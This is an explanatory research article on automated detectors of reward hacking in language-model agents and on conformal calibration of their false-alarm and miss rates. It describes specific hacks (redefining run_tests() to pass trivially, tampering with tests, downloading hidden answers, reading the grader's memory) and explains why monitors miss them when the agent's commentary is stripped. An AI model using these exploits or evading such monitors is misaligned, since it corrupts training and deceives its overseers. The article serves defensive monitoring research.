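# Distribution-free guarantees for automated detectors of reward hacking

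## What does a reward-hacking detector do, and what would it mean to guarantee its error rate?

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a reward or a test without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. It is best known from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward is nearly always a proxy for what developers want, such as passed tests for working code or approving ratings for good advice. If a model earns the reward without doing the task, training strengthens that behaviour as readily as it strengthens honest success. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces the pattern from a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race to this year's coding agents, which hard-code the answers to the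 tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give an unusually clean example of reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. Passing every test earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. The model could exploit a loophole by including its own definition of run_tests() in its answer, which would replace the real one. A run_tests() that did nothing would then pass every test. Nobody prompted the model to try this, but all ten training runs without a detector ended with the model doing it. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, and others printed the test values without comparing them with anything.

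The policy is the AI model being monitored, treated as a probability distribution over its actions in each situation. A run is the full sequence of steps the policy takes in one attempt at a task. A run that contains reward hacking is a hack. Any other run is honest, even if it fails at the task, for example because the submitted code is wrong.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define a hack formally. For a prompt x and a response y, let R(x, y) be 1 if the automatic check accepts the response and 0 if not, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. A hack is any response with R = 1 and c = 0. (This is a little wider than ordinary usage, since it includes innocent bugs that the tests miss.) A hack gets the same reward as a correct answer, and Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record of prompts, responses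 and rewards alone whether it contains any hacks. Knowledge of what counts as correct has to come from outside the record, for instance from an audit, which is a careful check by a person or a much stronger verifier that establishes whether a run was a hack.

What counts as a hack is partly a choice. An agent that deletes one failing test and still fails another has gained nothing, so by the definition above it has not hacked. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, label such attempts as positives anyway, arguing that training should discourage them too. The prompt's wording also matters. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", and it used a chess engine in 20 of 20 attempts. When the prompt defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used an engine in 0 of 5.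 Any guarantee about hacks therefore depends on the definition used by the people who labelled the runs.

### What detectors look at

A detector is an automated system that gives each run a suspicion score. The most common kind is a second language model that reads the transcript. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed prompt to get a probability, from 0 to 100, from each of six off-the-shelf models that the transcript showed reward hacking. This method needs no training, and the output can include reasons for the score. But the decisive evidence may be outside the transcript, in the grader's source code or the test machine's configuration. In a small experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

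A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) estimates a probability of hacking at each token (a word or piece of a word), averages over the whole response, and calls the response a hack if the average reaches 0.5. One of the probes that Jiang and colleagues trained averages only the eight highest token scores, so that a short burst of evidence is not diluted in a long response. Probes require little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations, but they need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

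Held-out tests check the policy's answer again without examining how the policy reached it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid 30% of the test cases for each programming problem, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. A solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspect, and the share of hidden tests it fails can serve as a score. The method produces both false positives and false negatives. A legitimate program that misses one edge case looks like a hack, and in three cases a shortcut by Anthropic's Claude Code passed the hidden tests.

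### From a score to two kinds of error

To turn scores into decisions, somebody picks a threshold. The detector flags every run that scores at or above it and clears the rest. Suppose that a policy produces 1,000 runs, of which 20 are hacks, and that the detector sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest runs | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
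| Hacks | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

A hacking share of 2% is within the wide range of current models. On the reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists results on the same benchmark from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

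The false-alarm rate is the share of honest runs that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of hacks that it clears, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The two rates have different denominators, and mixing these up causes much confusion. Although the detector flags only 5% of honest runs, 49 of its 65 alarms, about three quarters, are false because honest runs far outnumber hacks.

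Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms from 49 to 10 but raise the misses from 4 to 8. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve shows this tradeoff for every possible threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of hacks caught on the vertical axis. The threshold in the table gives the point (5%, 80%), and the higher one gives roughly (1%, 60%). A good detector's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner.

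The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, with ties counting half. If two hacks score 90 and 40 and three honest runs score 60, 40 and 10, the hack at 90 scores higher than all three honest runs, while the hack at 40 scores higher than one, ties with one and scores lower than one. The total is 4.5 out of 6 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that honest runs tend to score higher than hacks, which does happen in practice. Detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained only on successful exploits had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 for ranking attempted shortcuts above honest runs, on problems where the agent could edit the tests.

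The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold in use. Quan and colleagues measured nearly equal AUROCs for Qwen 3.5 Flash (0.962) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.960). With the threshold at 50 out of 100, Qwen flagged 3.5% of the honest responses and Gemini 2.2%. On the 980 honest runs in the table, that would be about 34 false alarms for Qwen and 22 for Gemini, even though Qwen has the slightly higher AUROC.

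### Three promises

"This detector has a guaranteed error rate of 5%" could mean at least three things.

A guaranteed error rate of at most 5% could mean that the detector flags at most 5% of honest runs, that it clears at most 5% of hacks, or that at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong. The third rate excludes runs on which the detector abstains and sends the run to a person. In symbols, the three rates are P(flagged | honest), P(cleared | hack) and P(wrong | verdict given), where the bar means "given that".

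A useless detector can easily satisfy each of these bounds. It can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. The bound on wrong verdicts is misleading when hacks are rare. The detector in the table gets 53 of its 1,000 verdicts wrong (5.3%), while one that cleared every run without reading it would miss all 20 hacks and still get only 2% wrong.

The bound on wrong verdicts, unlike the other two, also depends on how common hacks are. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, ran 17 language models without telling them to cheat and found hacks in 2.9% of runs on narrow programming tasks and 30.5% on open-ended research tasks. If the detector's false-alarm rate stays at 5% and its miss rate at 20%, but the share of hacks among all runs rises from 2% to 30.5%, the share among the runs it clears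 rises from 0.4% (4 of 935) to about 8.5% (61 of 721).

Different users of a detector need different guarantees. Someone training a model uses the flags to subtract reward or to drop runs from the training data, so each false alarm penalizes or discards an honest run, and they first need a bound on the false-alarm rate. But that bound is not enough. Wong and colleagues set their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, found that light and infrequent penalties failed to stop the hacking, and recommended that trainers tolerate more false alarms to catch more hacks. A trainer who takes that advice still needs to know how many honest runs will be flagged.

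When an evaluator publishes a figure for a model, such as the share of tasks it can solve, the figure is only as reliable as the verdicts on the model's runs. The evaluator therefore needs a bound on wrong verdicts, above all on hacks among the runs counted as real successes. In an example from Rogero, METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up, and did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

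A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writer usually cannot say how often the policy will hack in deployment, so they have to show that the detector would catch hacks if they occurred. This requires a bound on the miss rate, which is probably the hardest of the three bounds to get because it needs labelled hacks that resemble future ones.

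### Guarantees and shuffled cards

Measuring a detector's error rate does not guarantee it, because the sample may be small and may not resemble future runs. Huang and colleagues tested a panel of three language models on 102 submissions that complied with the rules and saw no false alarms, but their 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs up to 3.6%. The panel also missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks, or 6.5%. Those hacks came from models that had permission to cheat, so the 6.5% may not hold for hacks that a policy comes up with unasked.

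A distribution-free guarantee is an error bound that holds for any finite number of labelled runs and any distribution of scores. Scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and a score of 80 doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of a hack. The bound fully accounts for the size of the sample, but it assumes that the labelled runs resemble the ones the detector will judge later. Specifically, the runs must be independent draws from one fixed source or meet a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability.

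A shuffled pack of cards has this property. Suppose we rank the suits so that no two cards tie, shuffle the pack, and deal twenty cards, the last one face down. The face-down card has a one in twenty chance of being the highest, the same as each of the others. This follows from the shuffle alone, so it would still be true if the cards had other numbers on them, even mostly tiny ones with a few in the millions, as long as no two were equal. The cards are not independent, because an ace of spades on the table cannot turn up again, but every order of the twenty is equally likely, which is enough for the result to hold.

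A detector's threshold is set using a calibration set, which consists of labelled runs that played no part in building the detector. Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering these runs and the next new run would not change their joint probability. If it holds for nineteen honest calibration runs and a new honest run, the new run has at most a one in twenty chance of scoring higher than all nineteen. Conformal calibration uses this fact to set thresholds.

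The assumption may not hold for an AI system that keeps learning. The calibration runs came from the policy as it was when people labelled them, and every update changes how likely each kind of run is, so new runs come from a different distribution. If the detector's verdicts also feed into the training, the updates can favour the hacks that the detector scores low.

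## How accurate are today's detectors, and why does a benchmark score not settle the error rate in use?

On mixed collections of runs, the best detectors now rank a hack above an honest run about 96% of the time. Their false-alarm and miss rates are much less stable, changing from one collection to the next and sometimes with the wording of the detector's prompt.

### One threshold, many error rates

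Quan and colleagues built RH-Detect by converting eleven public datasets to a common format, and tested their six detectors on six of the eleven. The test had 5,021 units, each a task prompt with one response, and about half of the responses were hacks. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC over all sources pooled, at 0.962. With the threshold at 50, it and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each classified 93% of the units correctly. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the six, had an AUROC of 0.817 and flagged 35.3% of the honest responses, while Gemini flagged 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano's scores are generally high, so raising the threshold would remove many of these false alarms but miss more hacks.

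An accuracy of 93% on a test set that is half hacks is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a policy that rarely hacks. Qwen's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it missed about 10% of the hacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 hacks, it would therefore raise 18 correct alarms and 34 false ones.

The rates also changed with the data. Two of the six sources contain long transcripts of agents using tools over many turns: MALT, from METR (2025), and TRACE, which Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Among detectors with results for every source, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower.

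Quan and colleagues also report the change in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hacks caught and the share of honest runs cleared), from which the false-alarm rates can be calculated. Qwen's rate rose from about 2% on the other four sources to between 9% and 10% on MALT and TRACE. GPT-5 Nano's fell from about 42% to about 7%, which explains why its accuracy was higher on the long transcripts. The threshold was 50 throughout, but it is hard to tell what caused these changes because MALT and TRACE differ from the other sources in length, tool format, types of hack and labelling method all at once.

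Training a detector on labelled hacks helps on some sources but not all. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the sources and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. The AUROC on the unseen source rose by 0.036 on average, but it fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable metric. Jiang and colleagues reported the highest recent figure, a mean AUROC of 0.997 per problem, by combining a probe with features of the final files. The drop on School of Reward Hacks is a reason for caution about that figure, because all 173,561 of their labelled runs came from one policy, Qwen3-8B.

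Labeling errors also limit how accurately a benchmark can measure a detector's error rate. METR's best prompted detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. But MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes benign without having reviewed them by hand, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect detector measured against these labels could appear to have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

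### An AUROC of 0.92 with most hacks missed

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 331 command-line tasks whose tests an agent can pass without doing the work. They told three frontier models to look for such shortcuts and kept 3,632 successful hacks, along with 2,352 honest solutions from runs without that instruction. GPT-5.4 then gave each run a suspicion score. It scored every hack in three versions: the complete transcript, one with the agent's remarks rewritten to avoid mentioning hacking, and one with the remarks deleted, leaving only the commands and their output.

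| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.968 | 82% |
| Remarks rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| Remarks deleted | 0.917 | 44% |

Deleting the remarks lowers the AUROC by only 0.05, but the miss rate at 5% false alarms triples, from 18% to 56%.

The AUROC is the average height of the ROC curve over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 5% is one twentieth of the total, so a 38-point drop across that range alone would lower the AUROC by only 0.38 × 0.05, or 0.019. Most false-alarm rates above 5% are too high to be useful, and the curve is still high there even with the remarks deleted. It has to average about 95% above the 5% mark for the AUROC to be 0.917.

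The AUROC is the share of pairs of one hack and one honest run in which the hack scores higher. Suppose a hack scores higher than 99% of honest runs when the agent's remarks are included, but higher than only 90% when they are removed. Its contribution to the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.90. But 10% of honest runs now score above the hack, so a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs will miss it. If 38% of hacks dropped this way, the AUROC would fall by 0.034 and the share of hacks caught by 38 percentage points.

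The same effect can separate two detectors. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model (14 million parameters) on the Terminal Wrench transcripts and compared it with GPT-5.4 on the same 442 test runs. The small model's AUROC was 0.965 and GPT-5.4's was 0.951. At 5% false alarms, the small model caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Both percentages are rough because the test had 219 honest runs, so the 5% threshold depends on about eleven of them. Belenky and colleagues used the test labels to find the threshold that gave 5% false alarms, so the percentages also leave out the error that comes from having to choose a threshold before deployment.

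There are reasons to be cautious about the Terminal Wrench figures. The complete transcripts still contain the instruction to hack, and Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words in the first two actions reaches an AUROC of about 0.97 on them, as good as GPT-5.4's. Even among the rewritten transcripts, their filter, which they set to over-flag, flagged references to that instruction in 34%. In the comparison with deleted remarks, Bercovich and colleagues removed the remarks from the hacks only and used the same scores for the honest runs in all three rows. If a policy wrote no remarks, its honest runs would lack them too, which could raise or lower their scores.

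Still, a detector that relies on the agent's commentary is vulnerable if the agent can control what it writes. Anthropic reports in a system card that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at carrying out hidden side tasks unnoticed, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be read alongside other considerations, including the limitations of monitoring. The effect of removing the commentary varies by detector. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their transcripts, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, while that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849.

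### Honest runs that look like hacks

All the honest runs in Bercovich and colleagues' test were successes by agents with no instruction to hack. Their dataset also has runs in which the agent received that instruction but did not hack successfully, because it either solved the task properly or earned no reward. GPT-5.4's median suspicion score was 0.94 for these runs and 0.05 for the ordinary successes. Belenky and colleagues left them out when they tested GPT-5.4 because, they argued, a judge is right to react when an agent discusses an instruction to cheat. That seems reasonable for comparing detectors. But a policy in training may also consider a shortcut and then do the task properly, and flagging that run would be a false alarm.

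Honest failures are probably a more common difficulty. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reconcile orders with delivery records. The visible score was the fraction of orders on its list that the agent had marked complete. The agent could raise it by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Kezendirane labelled the runs by replaying the recorded actions, then repaired the final state and checked whether the score fell, to see if the manipulation had worked. Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to manipulate the score and 35 were honest failures. Most of these failures had scores higher than the agent had earned.

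As a detector, the same Llama model caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the 35 failures with one prompt. With another, it caught 13 attempts but flagged 20 failures. The AUROCs for separating attempts from honest failures with inflated scores were 0.64 and 0.70, so rewording the prompt mostly traded missed attempts for false alarms. On the same inputs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught 9 attempts and flagged one failure. Its AUROC was 0.80, higher than Llama's but far below the 0.960 it reached on RH-Detect. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with only 14 attempts, the 95% interval for the 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93.

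Kezendirane then wrote scripted runs in which the agent raises the fraction of orders completed by adding orders from outside the task to its list and completing those. None of the prompts named this trick. Gemini flagged 0 of 25 such runs, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Its explanations usually described the extra orders correctly but did not call them manipulation. A check with two fixed rules, which had caught all 14 of the earlier attempts, also flagged none of the 25. Given the plain log, Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but every one of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing orders.

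### Evidence outside the transcript

In the transcript-only experiment in *BenchShield* mentioned earlier, the language model was right only 36.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced sample. The sample was small (40 hacking and honest runs from 26 tasks, with three trials each), but the result is far below the 93% on RH-Detect. The detector was Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort, while RH-Detect's detectors were mostly cheap models, so a weak model does not explain the gap.

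The two tests use different kinds of cases. About 73% of the units in Quan and colleagues' test come from two datasets of short tasks in which researchers had prompted a model to produce the hacks. The text contains much of what a detector needs. School of Reward Hacks, one of the sources, states the metric in the prompt, and another source shows the grader's code. By contrast, the transcript-only test in *BenchShield* accompanied a larger test on 60 tasks that the researchers chose because the task files alone were not enough to determine whether an agent had hacked.

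In one task, an agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One run built a program to do this from the records. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs received full reward. The task allowed network access and the second run's file was valid, so calling it a hack depends on knowing what the downloaded files were.

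The transcript can also make an attempt look more successful than it was. *BenchShield*'s annotators found many episodes that fit none of their categories of cause. In about half of these, the agent had relied on a feature of its workspace that the grader ignored. The annotators could settle such cases only because the reward records and the grader's output were still available. If an episode counts as hacking only when the agent gets the reward, a detector needs those records too.

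Given records from the machines that ran the tasks, the full BenchShield system gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and abstained on the rest. Its verdicts were 96% accurate. The 126 runs include 34 of the tasks' own reference solutions, all of which it judged correctly. Without them, its accuracy is about 95% (87 of 92). The transcript-only test used a different set of runs, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole difference between 36% and 96%.

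Machine records are not always enough either. In one task, the agent had to submit a program for grading mathematical answers. The program it submitted looked for the expected verdict in the memory of whatever program called it. That code ran only when the official grader loaded it, after the agent had finished, so the agent's recorded actions broke no boundary and the evidence was in the submitted file instead.

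### What moves the curve

A stronger model and better evidence both improve the ROC curve itself, and comparing runs with one another may too. Claude Code wrote the 517 synthetic transcripts in TRACE, 268 of hacks and 249 of honest runs, and software engineers checked them. Deshpande and colleagues had detectors judge the runs singly and in groups of five or ten. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single runs and 63% in groups.

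The figure is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks caught, as its name suggests. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that are hacks with the share of hacks flagged, and the macro version averages this with the same calculation for honest runs. On TRACE's mixture, tossing a coin would score about 50% and flagging nothing would score about 33%, so a detector that flags very little can score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged only hacks on TRACE but missed most of them. When it judged runs in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 points.

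Grouping can make a detector's error rate less stable, because each run's score depends on the other runs in its group. Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors got better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest runs in a group rose from 25% to 90%. If flagging also depends on that share, the false-alarm and miss rates will shift whenever the policy hacks more or less often. A detector that reads one run at a time need not have this problem.

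Other uses of detectors are harder than classifying whole runs. HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), tests whether a monitor can pick out the commands that carried out a hack. Wong and colleagues found that realistic detectors gave worse results when used in training than their validation accuracy suggested.

Calibration chooses a point on a detector's ROC curve but doesn't change the curve. If GPT-5.4 judges the Terminal Wrench hacks without seeing the agent's remarks, a threshold set for exactly 5% false alarms will still miss 56% of the hacks, and catching more with the same scores means accepting more false alarms. Calibration can fix a threshold like the one that gave GPT-5 Nano a false-alarm rate of 42% on some sources and 7% on others. With enough labelled honest runs from the policy the detector will monitor, one can find the threshold that gives 5% false alarms on that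 policy.

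## How does conformal calibration bound the false-alarm rate?

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold by rank. It flags a new run only if very few of the runs that people have labelled honest have suspicion scores at least as high. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe this version of the method as outlier detection. Here the honest runs are the clean data and a hack is an outlier.

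### The rule and its proof

Start with the n honest runs in the calibration set, and score each of them. When a new run arrives with score s, compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and flag the run if p ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The 1 in the numerator counts the new run itself.

With n = 199 and α = 5%, the rule flags a new run when (1 + count)/200 ≤ 0.05. This means at most nine calibration scores are at or above the new one, so the run must score above the tenth-highest calibration score. Suppose the ten highest are 97, 95, 91, 90, 88, 84, 83, 79, 76 and 74, and the other 189 are below 70. A new run that scores 80 has seven calibration scores above it, so p = 8/200 = 4% and the rule flags it. A run that scores 72 has ten above it, so p = 11/200 = 5.5% and the rule does not flag it.

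Suppose the new run is honest and no two scores tie. There are now 200 honest runs, and 1 + count is the new run's rank among them, counting from the top. If the 200 runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The rule flags ranks 1 to 10, so it flags an honest run with probability 10/200, or 5%. For other values of n and α, the rule flags the top k ranks, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, so it flags an honest run with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

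The argument uses exchangeability only once, to establish that all ranks are equally likely. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the bound. It would flag about 5% of honest runs, but also only about 5% of hacks.

Angelopoulos and Bates also note that the guarantee always holds, but its usefulness depends on the score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a real example with a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The probe ranked single attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

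If a run has p = 4%, few honest runs score as high as it does. This doesn't mean the run has a 4% chance of being honest, because that chance also depends on how common hacks are, which the formula for p doesn't include.

The detector also has to be final before calibration starts. If its developers trained it on the calibration runs, or chose its prompt by trying several on them, it will tend to score those runs lower than new honest runs, and the threshold will be too low. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sets the threshold for its reward-tampering detector at the 90th percentile of the anomaly scores in the detector's training data. That threshold flags about a tenth of the training data by construction, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the share of new runs flagged.

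### What 5% means for a single calibration set

The proof averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the next run. In practice, a developer collects one calibration set and uses its threshold for thousands of runs. Once the threshold is fixed, the detector has a definite false-alarm rate on future honest runs, and this realised rate may be above or below 5%. If the 199 calibration runs happen to include too few suspicious-looking honest runs, the threshold will be too low and the realised rate too high.

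If runs are drawn independently and no scores tie, the distribution of the realised false-alarm rate is known exactly. The 199 calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into 200 intervals, and a new honest run falls into each interval with an average probability of 1/200. The rule flags runs in the top ten intervals, so the realised rate is the total probability of those ten. It follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 10 and 190. Its mean is 10/200 = 5%, and its standard deviation is √(10 × 190 / (200² × 201)), or about 1.5 percentage points.

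If 1,000 developers each labelled their own 199 honest runs, their actual false-alarm rates would average 5%, but about 460 developers would have a rate above 5%, and about 50 would have a rate above 7.8%.

The average guarantee covers only the mean of this distribution. Yang and Hong (2025) use conformal prediction to screen insurance claims in *A New Approach to Detecting Insurance Fraud*, and they explain the guarantee as the share of correct predictions in an endless sequence. For the threshold rule, this explanation holds only if each prediction uses a fresh calibration set. If a developer keeps one unlucky set, the false-alarm rate will settle at, say, 7%, and running the detector on more runs will not lower it.

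A high-probability guarantee instead keeps the realised rate at or below α for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5% of them. This requires raising the threshold until the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution is no higher than α. With 199 honest runs and α = 5%, the detector must flag only runs that score above the fifth-highest calibration score. About 97% of calibration sets then give a realised rate of at most 5%, compared with just under 94% if the detector flags runs above the sixth-highest score. The higher threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2.5%, half of what the user was willing to accept, but it also means the detector catches fewer hacks.

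Gao uses this rule and credits it to Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that looks for the classifier with the fewest misses among those that keep false alarms within a set limit. The exact Beta distribution is worth computing because it gives a tighter limit than a simpler formula due to Vovk, which Duchi reviews in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. Under that formula, the realised rate exceeds α + γ with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). For the threshold at the tenth-highest of 199 scores, the formula gives a 95% upper limit of 13.7%, compared with 7.8% from the Beta distribution.

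### The smallest usable calibration set

The rule cannot flag any run unless 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, because p is never below 1/(n + 1). This requires at least 19 honest calibration runs for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%. With 15 runs, a new honest run would outscore all of them with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so even flagging only runs that score above the highest calibration score would exceed a 5% bound.

*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that help plan machine maintenance. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor needed 99 calibration engines but had only 50, so its threshold was infinite and it never intervened.

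The high-probability guarantee requires more calibration runs. The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score. With this threshold, the realised false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the calibration runs is among the 5% of honest runs that the detector scores highest. Each calibration run has a 95% chance of falling outside this group, so all n independent runs fall outside it with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 runs. The same calculation for α = 1% gives 299 runs.

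Multiplying the probabilities requires independent draws, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone is not enough. Fifty-nine attempts at the same three tasks would not qualify, because they are not independent. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates a web application, there were only 23 independent honest units for calibration, and even a 10% target needs 29. The threshold was therefore infinite, and the monitor raised no false alarms. Gao counts this as an abstention because the monitor could not have raised any alarm.

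The table shows where the threshold goes for α = 5%, with 95% confidence for the high-probability guarantee.

| Honest calibration runs | Average guarantee: flag above the | High-probability guarantee: flag above the | Average false-alarm rate with the high-probability threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | highest score | no usable threshold | – |
| 59 | 3rd-highest | highest score | 1.7% |
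| 199 | 10th-highest | 5th-highest | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th-highest | 39th-highest | 3.9% |

With the average guarantee, the false-alarm rate averages 5% in every row. The high-probability guarantee is therefore much more conservative with 59 runs than with 999. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. For a target rate of 10%, they calculate that keeping the realised rate within five percentage points of the target in 90% of calibration sets takes 102 calibration points, and keeping it within one percentage point takes 2,491.

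### Judges that answer in round numbers

We have assumed so far that no two scores tie. But a language model asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 tends to give a round number like 90 or 95 rather than 91.3, so many runs share the same score.

Suppose the user accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, and a judge gives 95 to three of the 199 honest calibration runs, 90 to nine of them, and less to the rest. A new run that scores 95 has p = 4/200 = 2%, so the rule flags it. For a new run that scores 90, twelve calibration runs score at least as high, so p = 13/200 = 6.5% and the rule clears it. The bound still holds, because counting ties against flagging can only lower the false-alarm rate. But the detector flags only about 1.5% of honest runs, well below the accepted 5%, and it misses every hack that scores 90.

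When scores tie, it also matters whether the rule flags runs that score exactly at the threshold. The tenth-highest calibration score here is 90. A rule that flagged every run scoring 90 or more would have flagged 12 of the 199 calibration runs, or 6%. A conformal rule can flag only runs that score strictly above the threshold.

One remedy is to break ties at random. In the example, flagging a random 70% of the runs that score 90 brings the false-alarm rate back to 5% on average, but two runs with the same score can then get different verdicts. Another remedy is to score each run several times and use the average, which produces more distinct values but takes more compute.

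### A worked system for email

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal calibration on detectors of phishing and spam, using a collection of 39,935 emails. The study did not involve reward hacking, but its set-up is very close to what a reward-hacking detector would need. It used three language models as detectors, with fixed prompts and weights, and computed p-values from 2,000 legitimate emails. It then tested the calibrated detectors on 3,911 other legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. For comparison, it also chose an ordinary threshold for each detector on a separate validation set. The target false-alarm rate was 1%.

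| Detector | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false alarms / caught | Conformal threshold: false alarms / caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on the task | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but GPT-4o's missed 44% of the unwanted emails. Its scores were so coarse that the next lower threshold would have broken the bound. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that detector for a 1% target.

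The comparison for Claude probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. A threshold that flags 4% of legitimate emails would flag about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, while a 1% target allows 17. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain that gap. More likely, the ordinary threshold equalled a score that many emails shared, so it flagged all of them, which a strict comparison would have prevented. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold chosen with hindsight could match the conformal one exactly. For BERT, whose scores have few ties, both methods met the target and the difference was small.

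Both remedies for ties helped GPT-4o catch more unwanted emails. Random tie-breaking raised the share caught from 56.4% to 80.0%, with false alarms averaging 1.1%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number. The averaging test let GPT-4o's answers vary between calls. A single call per email gave 33 distinct scores and caught 28.5% of the unwanted emails, while the average of three calls gave 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2%. The false-alarm rate was about 0.5% with either one call or three.

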